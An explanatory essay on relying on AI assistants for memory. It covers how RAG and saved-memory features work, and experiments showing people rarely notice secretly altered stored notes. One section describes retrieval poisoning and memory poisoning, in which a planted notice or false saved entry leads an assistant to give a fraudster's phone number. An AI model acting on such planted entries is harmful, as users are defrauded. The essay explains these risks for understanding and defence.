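# Relying on AI to remember: what people stop checking, and what happens when the stored knowledge is corrupted

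## Outside memory, from notebooks to AI assistants

People have long kept part of what they know outside their heads, in notebooks, address books and other people's memories. AI assistants now do some of this work. A person asks a question in ordinary language, and the assistant searches a collection of documents, or its own notes about that person, and replies in a sentence or two. This saves effort, but the person may no longer have their own copy of the fact to check the reply against.

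Suppose a tenant's heating fails in January. She knew the heating engineer's phone number by heart some years ago, but has since let her AI assistant keep it. When she asks for it, the assistant immediately gives her a number. But someone has replaced the stored number with that of a stranger, who will ask for her card details before sending anyone. The reply looks just as it would with the right number. To notice the change, she must either remember something of the old number or have a reason to check something besides the reply.

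Psychologists call her habit cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review of the research, includes small physical acts, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, as well as setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Tilting the head stores nothing, but this section is about offloading that uses an external store, meaning any place outside the brain where someone keeps information for later. Sam Gilbert, who studies offloading, gives the simple example of writing down a shopping list instead of remembering it, in the Psychonomic Society interview *For a cognitive boost, offload it*. Offloading isn't harmful in itself. *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive information seeking with AI, describes notes, calculators and web searches as supports for thinking, and says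 problems begin when people hand over work they need to do themselves in order to learn or to judge.

Other people can also serve as external memory. In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed transactive memory, a shared system in which each member of a group keeps some of the knowledge and knows who holds the rest. For example, a husband may rely on his wife to remember a relative's birthday. "You just have to remember who knows it," Wegner told Harvard Magazine. Each partner takes on the subjects that clearly fall to him or her, and pays just enough attention to the other's subjects to know what they cover. This division takes time and practice to develop. A study of older couples has an example in its title, "I remember where the galaxies are and you remember where the stocks are".

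Wegner later extended the idea to computers, in experiments on search engines that found what is now called the Google effect. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), work on transactive memory looks at three features of a partnership: specialization (the members know different things), coordination (they combine what they know without much friction) and credibility (they trust one another's knowledge). Akgun and Toker developed a measure that applies all three to people working with generative AI. If the AI's stored knowledge is corrupted, people's trust in it can lead them to accept the errors.

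But an assistant is a poor match for the wife in Wegner's example. If the tenant had asked her husband for the number, he might have hesitated, or objected that the number she had just read out was not the one he dialed in March, and she could have asked him who gave it to him. If a stranger had told him a new number last week, he would probably remember being told a different one before that, and might mention it. A notebook does none of this. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay on how AI companies market memory, contrasts a log with a friend, who "forgets, misremembers, and checks in".

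People forget, so a written list is usually more reliable than a spouse for phone numbers. But a list doesn't react when its contents change. An assistant falls somewhere in between, because it converses like a partner while its store behaves like a file. If the tenant asks whether it is sure and it only rereads the same entry, she gets more reassurance but no new evidence that the number is right. Verification means testing an answer against something other than the answer itself, such as the engineer's last invoice. Endorsement means accepting what the store returns, either as correct or as what one originally put there.

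### How an assistant finds a fact in documents

In AI-mediated recall, a person retrieves a fact by asking an AI system, which searches a store of information and words the answer. *Doom Researching* describes generative AI as turning information into fluent language that resembles the user's own reasoning, whereas an ordinary web search ends by pointing to pages.

An AI assistant uses a language model to produce its text. The model learns from a large body of text, and its knowledge stays fixed after training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), lists the consequences: the model's knowledge may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, it does not cover a client's files or yesterday's news, and the model tends to invent an answer where it has none. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which fetches passages from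 a document collection and gives them to the model to answer from. The term dates from a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues.

Suppose the tenant's landlord has set up a question box that draws its answers from the building's forty documents, including the welcome pack, the insurance policy and the rules for the bicycle shed. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, describes the steps such a system goes through. Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text and splits it into chunks, perhaps a paragraph each. One chunk from the welcome pack reads "In the event of boiler breakdown, contact Harlow & Sons", followed by a phone number. A separate program, the embedding model, then converts every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that works rather like a map reference. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers,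 so they lie near each other on the map. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, note that chunks lying close together are more likely to be retrieved together.

Now the tenant types, "My radiators are cold, who do I call?" The same embedding model turns her question into a vector, and the system looks for the chunks whose vectors are most similar. Her question and the boiler chunk have hardly a word in common, but they are about the same thing. A common measure of similarity, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives in full, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

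sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

Here q is the question's vector and e is a chunk's. The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their direction counts. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question is (4, 1), the boiler chunk is (5, 2) and a chunk about the bicycle shed is (1, 5). The boiler chunk scores 22 divided by about 22.2, or 0.99. The bicycle chunk scores 9 divided by about 21.0, or 0.43. The system fetches the boiler chunk and inserts it into the prompt, which is the text given to the language model. The model then writes a reply telling the user to call Harlow & Sons and giving the number.

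That calculation measures whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether it is true. A passage about boiler breakdowns with a false phone number will score about as well as one with the correct number.

In the form just described, the language model takes no part in the search and only phrases what it receives. In the newer agentic form, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. This helps with questions that need several steps, but it does not widen the collection. Tang and colleagues observe that, in the systems they examined, the agent chooses what to retrieve but has no control over what the collection contains. If the landlord's folder holds only one number for the engineer and that number is wrong, an agent that searches the folder five times with different phrasings will still find the wrong number.

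### How an assistant keeps notes about its user

Unlike the landlord's folder, which exists whether or not the tenant ever uses it, persistent memory consists of notes that an assistant keeps about a particular user or task and rereads in later conversations. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts this with the context window, which holds the text a model can take in at one time and starts empty in each new session.

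Suppose the tenant tells her assistant in March, "Our heating engineer is on 555-0142, remember that." The assistant writes a note, "User's heating engineer: 555-0142", and the system stores it. In January she opens a new conversation and asks for the number. The system gives the model the note with her question, and the model replies as if it remembered the March conversation, but it has only read a line of text and would have read any other line the same way.

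Early versions worked much like this. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about ChatGPT's memory, the feature began in April 2024 and depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that reviews past chats and writes the memory without being told to. The 2026 version also revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

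This is more useful than a list of dictated notes, but the user is less involved in writing it. Such a log records, in Gaertner's words, "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, so the memory can also draw on sentences written by other people. The page also explains that a saved memory is stored separately from the chat that produced it and remains when the user deletes that chat, so if the tenant deletes her March conversation, she keeps the note but loses the words she typed.

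Users can also move notes from one company's assistant to another's. In March 2026 Google launched a tool that brings a user's memories from other assistants into Gemini as a block of pasted text. Google has since given users a view of what Gemini remembers about them. *I looked at Gemini's new Memory summary* (Schwartz, 2026) describes it as a way to see and adjust those memories.

### Where a false item can enter

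The tenant's wrong number could have entered in three places: the document collection, the assistant's saved notes, or the wording of the answer.

A new notice headed "Boiler emergencies: updated contact" can corrupt the collection without any change to the welcome pack, provided that it scores well against the questions tenants ask. When this is done deliberately, security researchers call it retrieval poisoning. The saved notes are open to a similar attack, memory poisoning, in which someone causes the assistant to save a false entry. A bad entry can do harm for longer than a bad reply, since the assistant may read it again in any later conversation where it seems relevant.

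The answer can also be wrong when both stores are free of errors. The model may swap two digits, merge two passages, or ignore the fetched text and answer from its training. A user who sees only the reply cannot tell which of these happened. Researchers have the same difficulty. Tang and colleagues point out that a test that scores only final answers does not distinguish evidence the system never found from evidence it found and ignored. They add that a citation does not prove the model used the source, because it may attach one to an answer it already had. Opening the cited document is still worthwhile because it shows whether the document and the answer agree, though not whether the document is right.

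There are also three causes to distinguish: honest error, staleness and tampering. An honest error is unintended, as when the landlord mistypes a digit, or the software splits the welcome pack so that the chunk with the phone number loses the next line, "valid until 31 December". A stale entry was correct when someone made it but no longer is, for example because the engineer has retired. Tampering means that someone deliberately changed or added an item so that whoever asks will get a false answer.

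A wrong phone number may look the same on the screen however the mistake got there, but the cause affects the chance of catching it. Typing errors occur at random, and some are easy to notice, as when a phone number is one digit short. A tamperer chooses which fact to change, gives the new number the right length and the local area code, and may also alter the second place where the tenant would look. Someone who has learned from years of ordinary mistakes to check only what looks odd may be good at catching typos but bad at catching a falsehood made to look normal.

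One possible defense is provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, who wrote it, when, and how it was changed. Provenance overlaps with integrity, which means that the information hasn't been altered since a given moment, but unaltered information can still be false. The retired engineer's number has perfect integrity, and so does the fraudster's notice, which nobody has altered since the fraudster uploaded it. For the notice, a full record of origin would be more useful than an integrity check, because it would show that the notice arrived last Tuesday from an account outside the landlord's office.

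Assistants usually have much less than this to go on. In the standard template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the model receives each fetched passage with a document number, source name and page number, along with an instruction to cite. The template has no field for an author, a date or a history of changes. ChatGPT can list the chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to a personalized reply, though OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". On some plans and platforms, saved memories also have a version history, where a user who thinks to look should be able to see that a phone number has changed.

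## What people remember when they expect to look it up

A user has little reason to open a version history unless the number on the screen seems wrong to her, and whether it does depends on how well she remembers the old number. Psychologists have studied memory for saved information, mostly with trivia, word lists and computer files. They generally find that people remember less of what they expect to have available later, though the most famous paper is not the best evidence for this.

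### The Google effect

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* in 2011. In the first, students answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to show whether each word they saw was blue or red, while keeping a six-digit number in mind. When someone is already thinking about a word's subject, the word tends to distract them from its color and slow their response. The students were slower with computer words such as "Google" than with words such as "Target", especially after hard questions. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people who don't know an answer start thinking about the internet.

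Later researchers could not reproduce this result. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments, including only the color-naming task from Sparrow's paper. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives p = 0.26 for the first round of data and p = 0.45 for both rounds together. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The difference was in the same direction as in the original, but the replication was larger, with 104 people in its first round and 234 in all, against 46 or 69 in the original (Sparrow's team has given both figures).

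Sparrow objected that the replicators had shown each word repeatedly, had asked for the six-digit number only once per block, and had used computer terms chosen in 2006. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (Hesselmann, 2020) addressed all of these objections in a German version that used newer words such as "Spotify", and still found no effect. After hard questions, the 89 people in the analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to respond to the others. Hesselmann also points out that the main figures in the 2011 paper are based on four words, which Sparrow's team may have picked after seeing the data. It seems safest not to rely on the color-naming result.

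Neither replication tested the other three experiments, which are the ones about memory. TIS Library's *Sparrow (2011)*, a page for psychology students, therefore goes too far in stating that attempts to replicate Sparrow's findings have failed.

In Experiment 2, sixty Harvard students read and typed 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half the students believed the computer would save what they typed and that they could consult it later. The others believed it would erase each entry. Within each group, the experimenters asked half the students to try to remember the statements. Everyone then wrote down as many as they could on blank paper. The students who expected erasure recalled about 12 statements, and those who expected to have the file recalled about 8. Asking students to remember the statements made no significant difference.

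Experiment 3 tested recognition. Students (28, judging by the reported statistics) typed statements and learned, for each one, that the computer had saved it, saved it to a particular folder, or erased it. They remembered the statements better when they believed the computer had erased them. They correctly recalled what had happened to 54% of the erased statements but only 30% of those saved without a folder, and they gave the right folder for 23% of those saved to one.

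In Experiment 4, 34 Columbia students saved 30 statements into a few folders with generic names such as "Facts" and "Items". They recalled 23% of the statements, but named the correct folder 49% of the time when asked about a particular statement. Sparrow and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that people remember where to find a fact when they have forgotten the fact itself. They acknowledged that the comparison was uneven, because questions like "What folder was the statement about the ostrich saved in?" contain a hint, and the students had to recall the statements on a blank sheet of paper without one.

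The study's own breakdown gives a further reason for doubt because, if anything, students remembered the folder more often when they also remembered the statement. On average, they recalled both in 17% of cases, the statement alone in 11%, the folder alone in 30%, and neither in 38%. So they knew the folder for about 61% of the statements they remembered (17 out of 28) and about 44% of those they had forgotten (30 out of 68).

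Knowing where to look is also less useful with an AI assistant than with folders. The tenant from the previous section asks the same assistant for every fact, so knowing where to look only means remembering to ask it. That doesn't help her find the invoice or email that the number came from.

The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, noted at the time that the experiments hadn't involved the internet, and that notebooks or friends might have produced similar results. That is a fair criticism of the name "Google effect". It also makes the finding more relevant to AI assistants, since people may remember less whenever they trust something else to store the information.

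### What it costs to count on a list

Stronger evidence comes from the University of Waterloo, where Megan Kelly, Evan Risko and colleagues have run many versions of one procedure. Participants write or type a list of words, then take a memory test with the list in front of them. They do this for three rounds, which teaches them to trust the list. In a later round the experimenters withhold it, but only some participants know beforehand. Everyone takes the same test without the list, so comparing the two groups shows how expecting to have it affects memory.

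In two early experiments, each with 64 students and lists of 20 spoken words, students who knew they would lose their list recalled about half the words, while those who expected to keep it recalled about 35%. Most of the difference was in the words at the start of the list. In one experiment, 77% of the students who expected to lose the list recalled the first word, compared with 42% of the others. Expecting to keep the list did not reduce recall of the last words. People normally remember the first words of a list well because they go over them repeatedly, and the last words because they have only just heard them. The students who expected to keep their list seem to have written each word down correctly and then not gone over it again. Later experiments found the overall drop in recall just as consistently, but the drop for the first words less consistently.

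In *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, Kelly and Risko (2022) examined how people studied words at their own pace in two online experiments, with 90 and 110 participants. Participants warned that their list would be gone recalled 47% of the words in one experiment and 43% in the other, while those who expected to have it recalled 24% and 26%. After this warning, people spent roughly half to three-quarters of a second longer on each word and were about twice as likely to report a memory strategy, such as making up a sentence to link several words.

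This extra effort accounted for only part of the difference. In separate analyses, the change in study time explained about a quarter of the effect, and the use of a strategy explained about two-fifths. Kelly and Risko suggest their measures may have missed some of the effort, because they asked about strategies only after the test. They also suggest that people may have been alarmed to find their list missing, which would have made it harder to recall what they knew.

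This kind of alarm would be less of a problem for the tenant, because nothing appears to be missing when her assistant gives her a false number. The laboratory figures may therefore overstate her loss. They could also understate it, because every participant had to type each word, whereas an assistant may save a phone number from an email that its user has barely read.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, do not yet give a good average for how much people forget of what they save. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, but their sources include studies of reading exams on screen and on paper, and of smartphone memory training for older people. The effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. These studies are too different for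 their average to measure this forgetting. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) is narrower, but it covers how much offloading improves performance, not what happens when the store disappears.

Probably the most useful figure for how much expecting to have notes reduces recall comes from *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?* (Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues, 2025), which reports a d of 0.8 or more in many earlier recall experiments, an effect psychologists count as large. Several of these experiments come from the same laboratory, but *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading* (2025), a review in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, also concludes that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start.

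However, saving information can make it easier to learn something new. In the version of *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning* published in 2015, Stone and Storm found that people who studied two computer files in turn remembered the second better if they had saved the first. Storm's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, is that people stop trying to remember the saved material and can concentrate on the new. Runge, Frings and Tempel (2020) found the benefit again across three experiments in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory*.

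Both the benefit and the drawback of saving information seem to depend on trust. In the 2015 paper, saving did not improve later learning when participants thought the saving process was unreliable. According to the title of a 2021 paper with Schooler on Benjamin Storm's publication list, people remember saved information less well than deleted information "if the saving process is perceived as reliable". Remembering less of what is reliably saved is a sensible way to use a limited memory, but after years of correct answers from an assistant, a person may remember very little that could help them notice a false one.

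### Why people remember less

The simplest explanation is that people try less hard to remember. If so, trusting a list should mainly weaken memories that take effort to form and have little effect on those that form easily. The loss of the opening words fits this prediction, and so does an experiment with 192 students, in which half saw one word in each list in large red letters. When students expected to have their list, they recalled far fewer words overall (30%, against 54% when they did not), but the red word still stood out in their memory.

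Another idea is that saving something works like an instruction to forget it. In directed forgetting experiments, researchers tell people which items they will need and which they can forget, and people later recall fewer of the items they were told they could forget. The two ideas overlap a good deal, because a leading account of directed forgetting is that people stop rehearsing those items. Both predict weaker memory for the start of a list. They are easier to tell apart by what people remember wrongly.

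Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, tested how expecting to keep a list affects false recall. They used lists of related words that left out one closely related word. A list might contain "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep", and people often "remember" the missing word. When experimenters tell people after each item whether to remember or forget it, false memories tend to become rarer along with true ones. Saving each word as one reads it seems similar, so the forgetting account suggested that people would falsely recall fewer words from a list they expected to keep.

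Forty students wrote down two intermixed lists, one of which they expected to have during the test. They recalled 42% of the words on that list and 78% of the words on the other. But 38% of them also recalled a word that had been left out of the list they expected to have, compared with 10% for the other list. A second group of forty had similar results, with 46% and 73% for the listed words and 35% and 13% for the missing word.

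Lu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the gist of a list, its general theme, from the exact words. A person who remembers the gist will easily think of "sleep". To reject it, they must remember the exact words well enough to notice that it wasn't among them. If trusting a store weakens memory for the exact words more than memory for the gist, people will recall fewer words from the list and more words that fit its theme but weren't on it.

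*Reduced relational and item-specific processing* (2025) reports that people who relied on a saved list had weaker memory both for individual items and for how the items were related. Memory for the gist can therefore suffer too, although it may still last longer than memory for the details.

Remembering the gist is not much use for a phone number. The tenant may remember that the engineer is local, that the firm is called something "& Sons", and that the number begins with 555, but a fraudster can match all of that. Only a few digits in a certain order distinguish the true number from the false one, and she is likely to forget that sort of detail.

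### Mistaking access for knowledge

Research on search engines suggests that people who have lost the details often don't know that they have lost them. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for explanations*, had people look up explanations for everyday questions online and then rate how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher than those who had not. Because the subjects were unrelated, what they had just read could hardly explain the difference. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people had mistaken access to information for their own understanding.

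Adrian Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, also found that people who used Google to answer general knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory and overestimated how much they would know without the internet. Gong and Yang estimate the average effect on this kind of confidence at 0.91, but the uncertainty range is wide, from 0.23 to 1.59.

People who know they can't remember a number have a reason to look for the invoice. But if they mistake a familiar-looking answer for something they already knew, they may feel they have checked it against memory, even though they have no separate memory of it.

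Most of this work predates AI assistants, but Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or without either. Soon afterwards, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap is large, but the groups were small. The task was also writing, and people may fail to remember sentences they never composed, whether or not they expect to see them again.

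Kazatchkova, Skorburg and Fiacconi (2026) also address handing over the work of producing material in their conference poster, *How does offloading generative processes to ChatGPT impact learning and memory?* They compare it to satellite navigation, which gets drivers to their destination but can keep them from learning the route. The Waterloo procedure with an assistant in place of the list would match the tenant's case more closely.

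Forgetting particular facts is different from becoming worse at remembering. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* which suggests that relying on AI can erode specific learned skills, but that basic mental abilities are probably more resilient. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which reminders may have given people fewer chances to learn to remember unaided. Even if the tenant's ability to remember is unaffected, she may still not know the number.

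### What is left to compare with the answer

The tenant has to see a number and judge whether it is the right one, which is easier than recalling it from nothing and closer to recognition. The evidence on recognition is more encouraging. Kelly and colleagues ran five experiments in which people studied 30 words and then picked them out among 30 new ones. Expecting to have the list reduced their ability to tell old words from new by a d of only 0.28. In the last experiment, with 118 people, participants recognized 81% of the studied words when they knew they would have no list and 75% when they expected one. They wrongly accepted about the same share of new words either way, 15% and 16%.

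So a person who has offloaded a fact may well recognize it on sight, even if they could not have produced it from memory. But the new items in these tests were different words, while a tampered entry is more likely to resemble the original. Telling 555-0142 from 555-0124 takes more than a sense of having seen something like it. Kelly and colleagues separated that sense of familiarity from recollection, which means remembering details of the moment when one saw the item. Across three of their experiments, they found evidence that trusting the list weakened recollection specifically. A near copy of the right number could therefore seem familiar to the tenant when she needs to recollect the original.

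People may also fail to account for this when they predict how much they will remember. In the last experiment, participants predicted about the same score whether or not they had expected to have the list, even though their actual scores differed.

All these participants had at least seen and written down the original words. In some experiments, researchers secretly alter people's lists to test how often they remember enough of the original to notice a change. But if an assistant saves a phone number from a document without the user reading it, she has no memory of the original, so a false number can't conflict with anything she remembers. The tenant can still check the number against the engineer's last invoice, but nothing in her memory will prompt her to do it.

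## What people notice when their stored notes are altered

Evan Risko's laboratory had people type lists, then secretly added a word about a minute later to test whether they would notice. Most people accepted the added word when they saw it in their list, and about half later remembered it as one of the original words. Telling people about earlier tampering helped, but many still missed the next change.

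### Adding a word to the list

*Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments. In the first, each student listened to about twenty unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into a text file. A researcher behind a partition then turned off the student's screen, and the student counted backward by sevens for 30 seconds. When the screen came back on, the student wrote the words on a sheet of paper and could consult the file while doing so. Beside each word, the student rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that it had been on the list they heard.

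For the first three rounds, the file contained only what the student had typed. In the fourth, while the student counted, the researcher typed an extra word at the top or in the middle of the file. The lists differed in length, so one extra line did not stand out. Afterward, the researcher asked three open questions, starting with whether anything had stood out about the experiment and ending with whether anything had in the final list. The researcher waited until a fourth question to tell the student that a word might have been added and ask them to pick it out.

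All 72 students wrote down the added word, but the result is less striking because 19 of them gave the word a confidence of 0%. There was no penalty for writing an extra word, and after three rounds with a reliable file, some students may have thought they were supposed to copy whatever was in it.

Students' confidence ratings averaged 79% for an added word in the middle of the list, 46% for one at the top, and 89% for the real words in the same round. Risko and colleagues had thought a change at the top might be easier to notice, since people tend to pay more attention to the start of a list. But students were also less confident in real words at the top (70%), which probably explains part of the difference.

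Few students brought up the change on their own. When the researcher asked about the final list, 44% of those with a word added at the top showed at least some knowledge of it, compared with 14% of those with a word added in the middle. Once they knew a word might have been added, 53% of the first group and 28% of the second picked it out. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time. So some students evidently remembered enough to find the false word but didn't mention it until asked.

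The University of Waterloo press release *How 'offloading' information could expose our memories to manipulation* (2019) states that people "rarely noticed the manipulation". This fairly describes what students reported unprompted, but their confidence ratings show that many had doubts.

It is hard to know whether people would do better or worse outside the laboratory. The students had typed every word less than a minute before, whereas the tenant stored her engineer's number ten months before she needed it. On the other hand, the students had nothing to lose by accepting a false word, while someone about to read out her card details might look harder. The researchers also left all the real words in place when they added a false one, but the fraudster replaced the tenant's number, so she couldn't compare the two on the screen.

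How well the false item fits its surroundings probably matters too. The words on each list were unrelated, so no added word could look out of place. Risko and colleagues suspect that people would more often notice "apple" added to a list of words about sleep, but would readily accept "sleep". A fraudster who chooses a phone number with the local area code is likewise adding an item that fits.

### From the file into memory

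The second and third experiments tested what people remembered after the file was gone. In Experiment 2, with 40 students, the researchers always put the added word in the middle. After the usual test and another 30 seconds of counting, they gave a surprise test without the file. Words appeared one at a time, and students judged whether each had been on the final list they heard.

Experiment 3, with 120 students, ended with the same surprise test but changed the earlier one, in which students had the file, to check whether people had only been copying. Instead of writing out the words, students saw them one by one and rated each on a four-point scale from "definitely not presented" to "definitely presented". About 78% still accepted the added word, nearly all of them with a rating of "definitely presented". Students accepted 98% of the real words.

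Copying therefore can't be the whole explanation. Habit may still have played a part, because almost every word in the test with the file was real and deserved the top rating. Students also took longer to accept an added word in the middle of the list (1.56 seconds on average) than others took to accept a real word in the same position (1.09 seconds), though the difference was less clear for words at the top. Some people may have sensed that something was wrong and accepted the word anyway.

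In the surprise test, students without their file accepted these shares of each kind of word as part of the final list:

| Kind of word | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real word from the final list | 66% | 70% |
| Word the researcher added to the final list | 60% | 48% |
| Real word from the third list | 40% | 35% |
| Real word from the first list | 16% | 18% |
| New word | 2.5% | 4% |

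The students had seen the added word in their own file a minute or so earlier. The test asked which words they had originally heard, so their mistake was about where they knew the word from. The same could happen to the tenant. If she reads the false number in January and dials it, it will look familiar in February because she has used it before.

Students who noticed the change at first were only partly protected from accepting it later. In Experiment 3, those who had rejected the added word with the file open still accepted it 26% of the time in a surprise test a little later, compared with 54% for those who had accepted it at first.

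Risko and colleagues compare their work with an earlier experiment by Cochran and colleagues (2016), in which people watched a crime, described it, and later saw doctored versions of their own answers. The doctored answers changed what people later remembered. These answers resemble an assistant's notes about its user even more closely than a word list does, because they record something the person said.

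### Measuring how well people can tell the words apart

Signal detection theory is a way to measure this confusion. It assumes that every word in a test feels familiar to some degree. Real words feel more familiar on average, but some false words feel more familiar than some real ones. A person accepts any word that feels more familiar than a certain cutoff, called the criterion. The criterion can be so low that they accept nearly every word, or so high that they accept only the words they feel sure about.

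The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average real word and the average false word, in units of how widely the feelings vary. Researchers calculate it from two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of real words that people accept, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of false words they accept. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If people accept real and false words equally often, d′ is zero, whether they accept most words or hardly any. d′ therefore measures how well people tell real words from false ones, separately from how willing they are to accept words in general.

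In Experiment 2, students accepted 66% of real words, 60% of added words and 2.5% of new words. For real words against new ones, d′ is z(0.66) − z(0.025) = 0.41 − (−1.96), or about 2.4. For real words against added ones, d′ is z(0.66) − z(0.60) = 0.41 − 0.25, or only about 0.16. At these values, a student asked to pick the real word from a pair would be right about 95% of the time if the other word was new, but about 54% of the time if it was added, which is little better than guessing.

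These values are approximate because they come from rates for the whole group. It would be better to calculate d′ for each person and then average the results, which can give a different answer because z is not linear. For example, a lenient person who accepts 98% of real words and 50% of false ones has a d′ of about 2.05, and so does a strict person who accepts 50% of real words and 2% of false ones. Together they accept 74% of real words and 26% of false ones, which gives a d′ of only 1.3.

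d′ can't be calculated for each student, because each saw only one added word. Their false alarm rate is therefore either 0% or 100%, and z is infinite for both. Having only one answer per person also makes the group estimate imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from 43% to 73%, so with the other rate held at 66%, d′ could be from slightly below zero to about 0.6. The same calculation for the larger Experiment 3 gives a d′ of about 2.3 for real against new words and 0.6 for real against added ones. It seems likely that people can usually tell their own words from added ones to some extent, but much less well than they can reject a word they have never seen.

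### Whether a warning helps

If people accept false entries because they trust the file, telling them that someone has tampered with it should make them more careful. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, tested this by adding a fifth round. After the fourth, they told participants which word had been added to the file and asked whether they had noticed it. Participants then typed a new list, and the researchers secretly added a word to that one as well.

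In the first experiment, 32 students judged words one by one with the file open. Only 19% said they had noticed the first added word. Before the notice, 94% (30 students) accepted the added word, and after it 72% (23 students) accepted the next one. Every student accepted a real word from the same part of the list both times.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 160 people online and gave only half of them the notice. This time people typed the words they remembered and were told to leave out any they thought had not been presented. To accept a false word, they therefore had to type it rather than just press the usual key.

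The share of people who typed the added word fell from 78% to 41% among those who received the notice and from 65% to 58% among those who did not. Part of the larger drop may be luck, because the group that received the notice happened to be more accepting beforehand. Comparing the two groups in the fifth round gives a smaller difference, 41% against 58%. Acceptance of real words fell only slightly, from 93% to 90% with the notice and from 94% to 88% without it.

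#### Better judgment or more caution

A warning can lead people to accept fewer false items either by improving their discernment (their ability to accept true items and reject false ones) or by making them more reluctant to accept anything. A warning that only made the tenant more cautious would serve her poorly, because she would begin to doubt correct phone numbers too.

Signal detection theory helps tell these apart. If the notice had only made people stricter, their criterion would have risen and d′ would have stayed the same. A rise large enough to cut acceptance of the added word from 78% to 41% should also have cut acceptance of real words from 93% to about 68%, but people still accepted 90% of them. By the same rough method as before, d′ rose from about 0.7 to 1.5 in the group with the notice and fell from about 1.2 to 1.0 in the group without it.

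This suggests that discernment improved, and Pereira and colleagues lean toward that view. But they also describe how caution alone might produce these results. If people felt sure about nearly all the real words and unsure about the added one, they could become much stricter about which words they accepted and still reject only the added one. The calculation above rules this out only by assuming that how sure people feel varies as much for false words as for real ones, which nobody checked.

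The people who noticed the first added word without any help seem to have been more cautious than discerning. In the second experiment, they had typed only 80% of the real words in the first three rounds, before any tampering, compared with 93% for everyone else. Pereira and colleagues suggest that these people needed more convincing before they accepted any word. Some of them may also have skipped the added word without noticing anything, since a person who skips one word in five will sometimes skip that one too.

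Even with the notice, most of the words that people left out were real. The lists contained 18 real words on average, so if people missed 10% of them, they left out about 1.8 real words each. They caught an added word 59% of the time, so they left out about three real words for every false one, though some of the omissions were surely oversights. An assistant's saved notes would normally contain far fewer than one false entry in nineteen, so if someone became suspicious in the same way, most of the entries they doubted would be correct. That suspicion is worthwhile if checking an entry takes only a moment, but it may not be if people discard whatever they doubt without checking.

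#### When the warning comes

People in these experiments received the notice before they typed the list that the researchers altered next, so they may have studied that list more carefully, inspected the file more carefully afterward, or both. If a news story in January makes the tenant worry about tampering, however, she can't go back to March and pay more attention to the number.

Pereira and colleagues' third experiment directly tested the role of studying. They told half of another 160 online participants that they would not have their fourth list during the test, and told the others that they would have it as usual. Then they gave everyone the list, with a word added in the middle. Of those who had expected to have the list, 66% typed the added word, compared with 44% of those who had expected to rely on memory. The two groups typed about the same share of the original words, 94% and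 91%. When later asked to pick out the added word, 75% of those who had expected to rely on memory succeeded, compared with 54% of the others.

The likely explanation is that people put more effort into memorizing a list they don't expect to keep, so they had a better memory to compare the list with. Pereira and colleagues raise another possibility, that people became suspicious when a list they had been told was unavailable appeared anyway. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

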